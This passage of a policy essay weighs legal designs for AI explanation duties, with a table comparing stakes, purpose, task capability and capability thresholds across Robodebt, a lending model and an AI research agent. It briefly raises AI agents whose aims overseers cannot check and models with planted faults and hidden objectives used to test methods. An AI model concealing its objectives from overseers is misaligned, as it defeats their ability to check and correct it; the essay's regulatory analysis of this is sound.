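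Sheh and Monteath would accept a plausible explanation instead of the true one when a service robot surprises its user. That is harmless when a robot takes a long route around a building. But they note that the user may be unable to tell the two apart, so a law that permits plausible explanations for convenience would need to exclude them from decisions that people may want to contest. Michael Hsu, a former acting US comptroller of the currency, wants banks and regulators to take a similarly practical approach to language models. He prefers decision-focused techniques to academic analysis, according to Risk.net's *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability*.

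Lawmakers could also relax an explanation requirement where a system has proved much better than people at a particular task. This is reasonable for hurricane forecasts, because their errors soon become visible, but not for decisions to refuse loans, where errors mostly stay hidden. Regulators would need new evidence for each task and after each important update, and companies would have an incentive to choose tests that their systems pass.

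A capability threshold instead adds duties when tests show that a model has dangerous or very advanced abilities. Some AI developers already use such thresholds in their safety policies. The table applies all four designs to Robodebt, to a lending model that is more accurate than any loan officer, and to an AI agent whose research people cannot check.

| What the duty depends on | Robodebt | Very accurate lending model | AI research agent |
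|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Explanation required | Explanation required | Required if lawmakers foresaw the harm |
| Purpose | Reasons for the person, the method for auditors | Reasons for the applicant, test results for the regulator | Evidence about the agent's aims for its overseers |
| Capability at the task | Explanation required | Duty relaxed | Unclear, because people can't judge the work |
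| Capability threshold | No extra duty | Probably no extra duty | Extra duty once the model passes the threshold |

The threshold is the only design aimed at systems whose work people cannot check, but on its own it would not have helped Robodebt's victims. It therefore makes more sense to add it to duties based on stakes and purpose than to replace them with it. An organisation could be required to tell people why it decided against them and which facts it used, however simple or advanced its system is. Duties to provide evidence from a model's internals could begin later, after researchers have tested the methods for obtaining it on models with planted faults and hidden objectives.

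Such a threshold has to leave developers enough time to prepare. If they must provide evidence about a model's aims only once the model can already do dangerous work, they may find that no method can produce that evidence. Lawmakers could set an earlier threshold at which developers have to start building and testing methods for producing it, and a later one beyond which they may not deploy the model without the evidence, even if the methods are still not ready.
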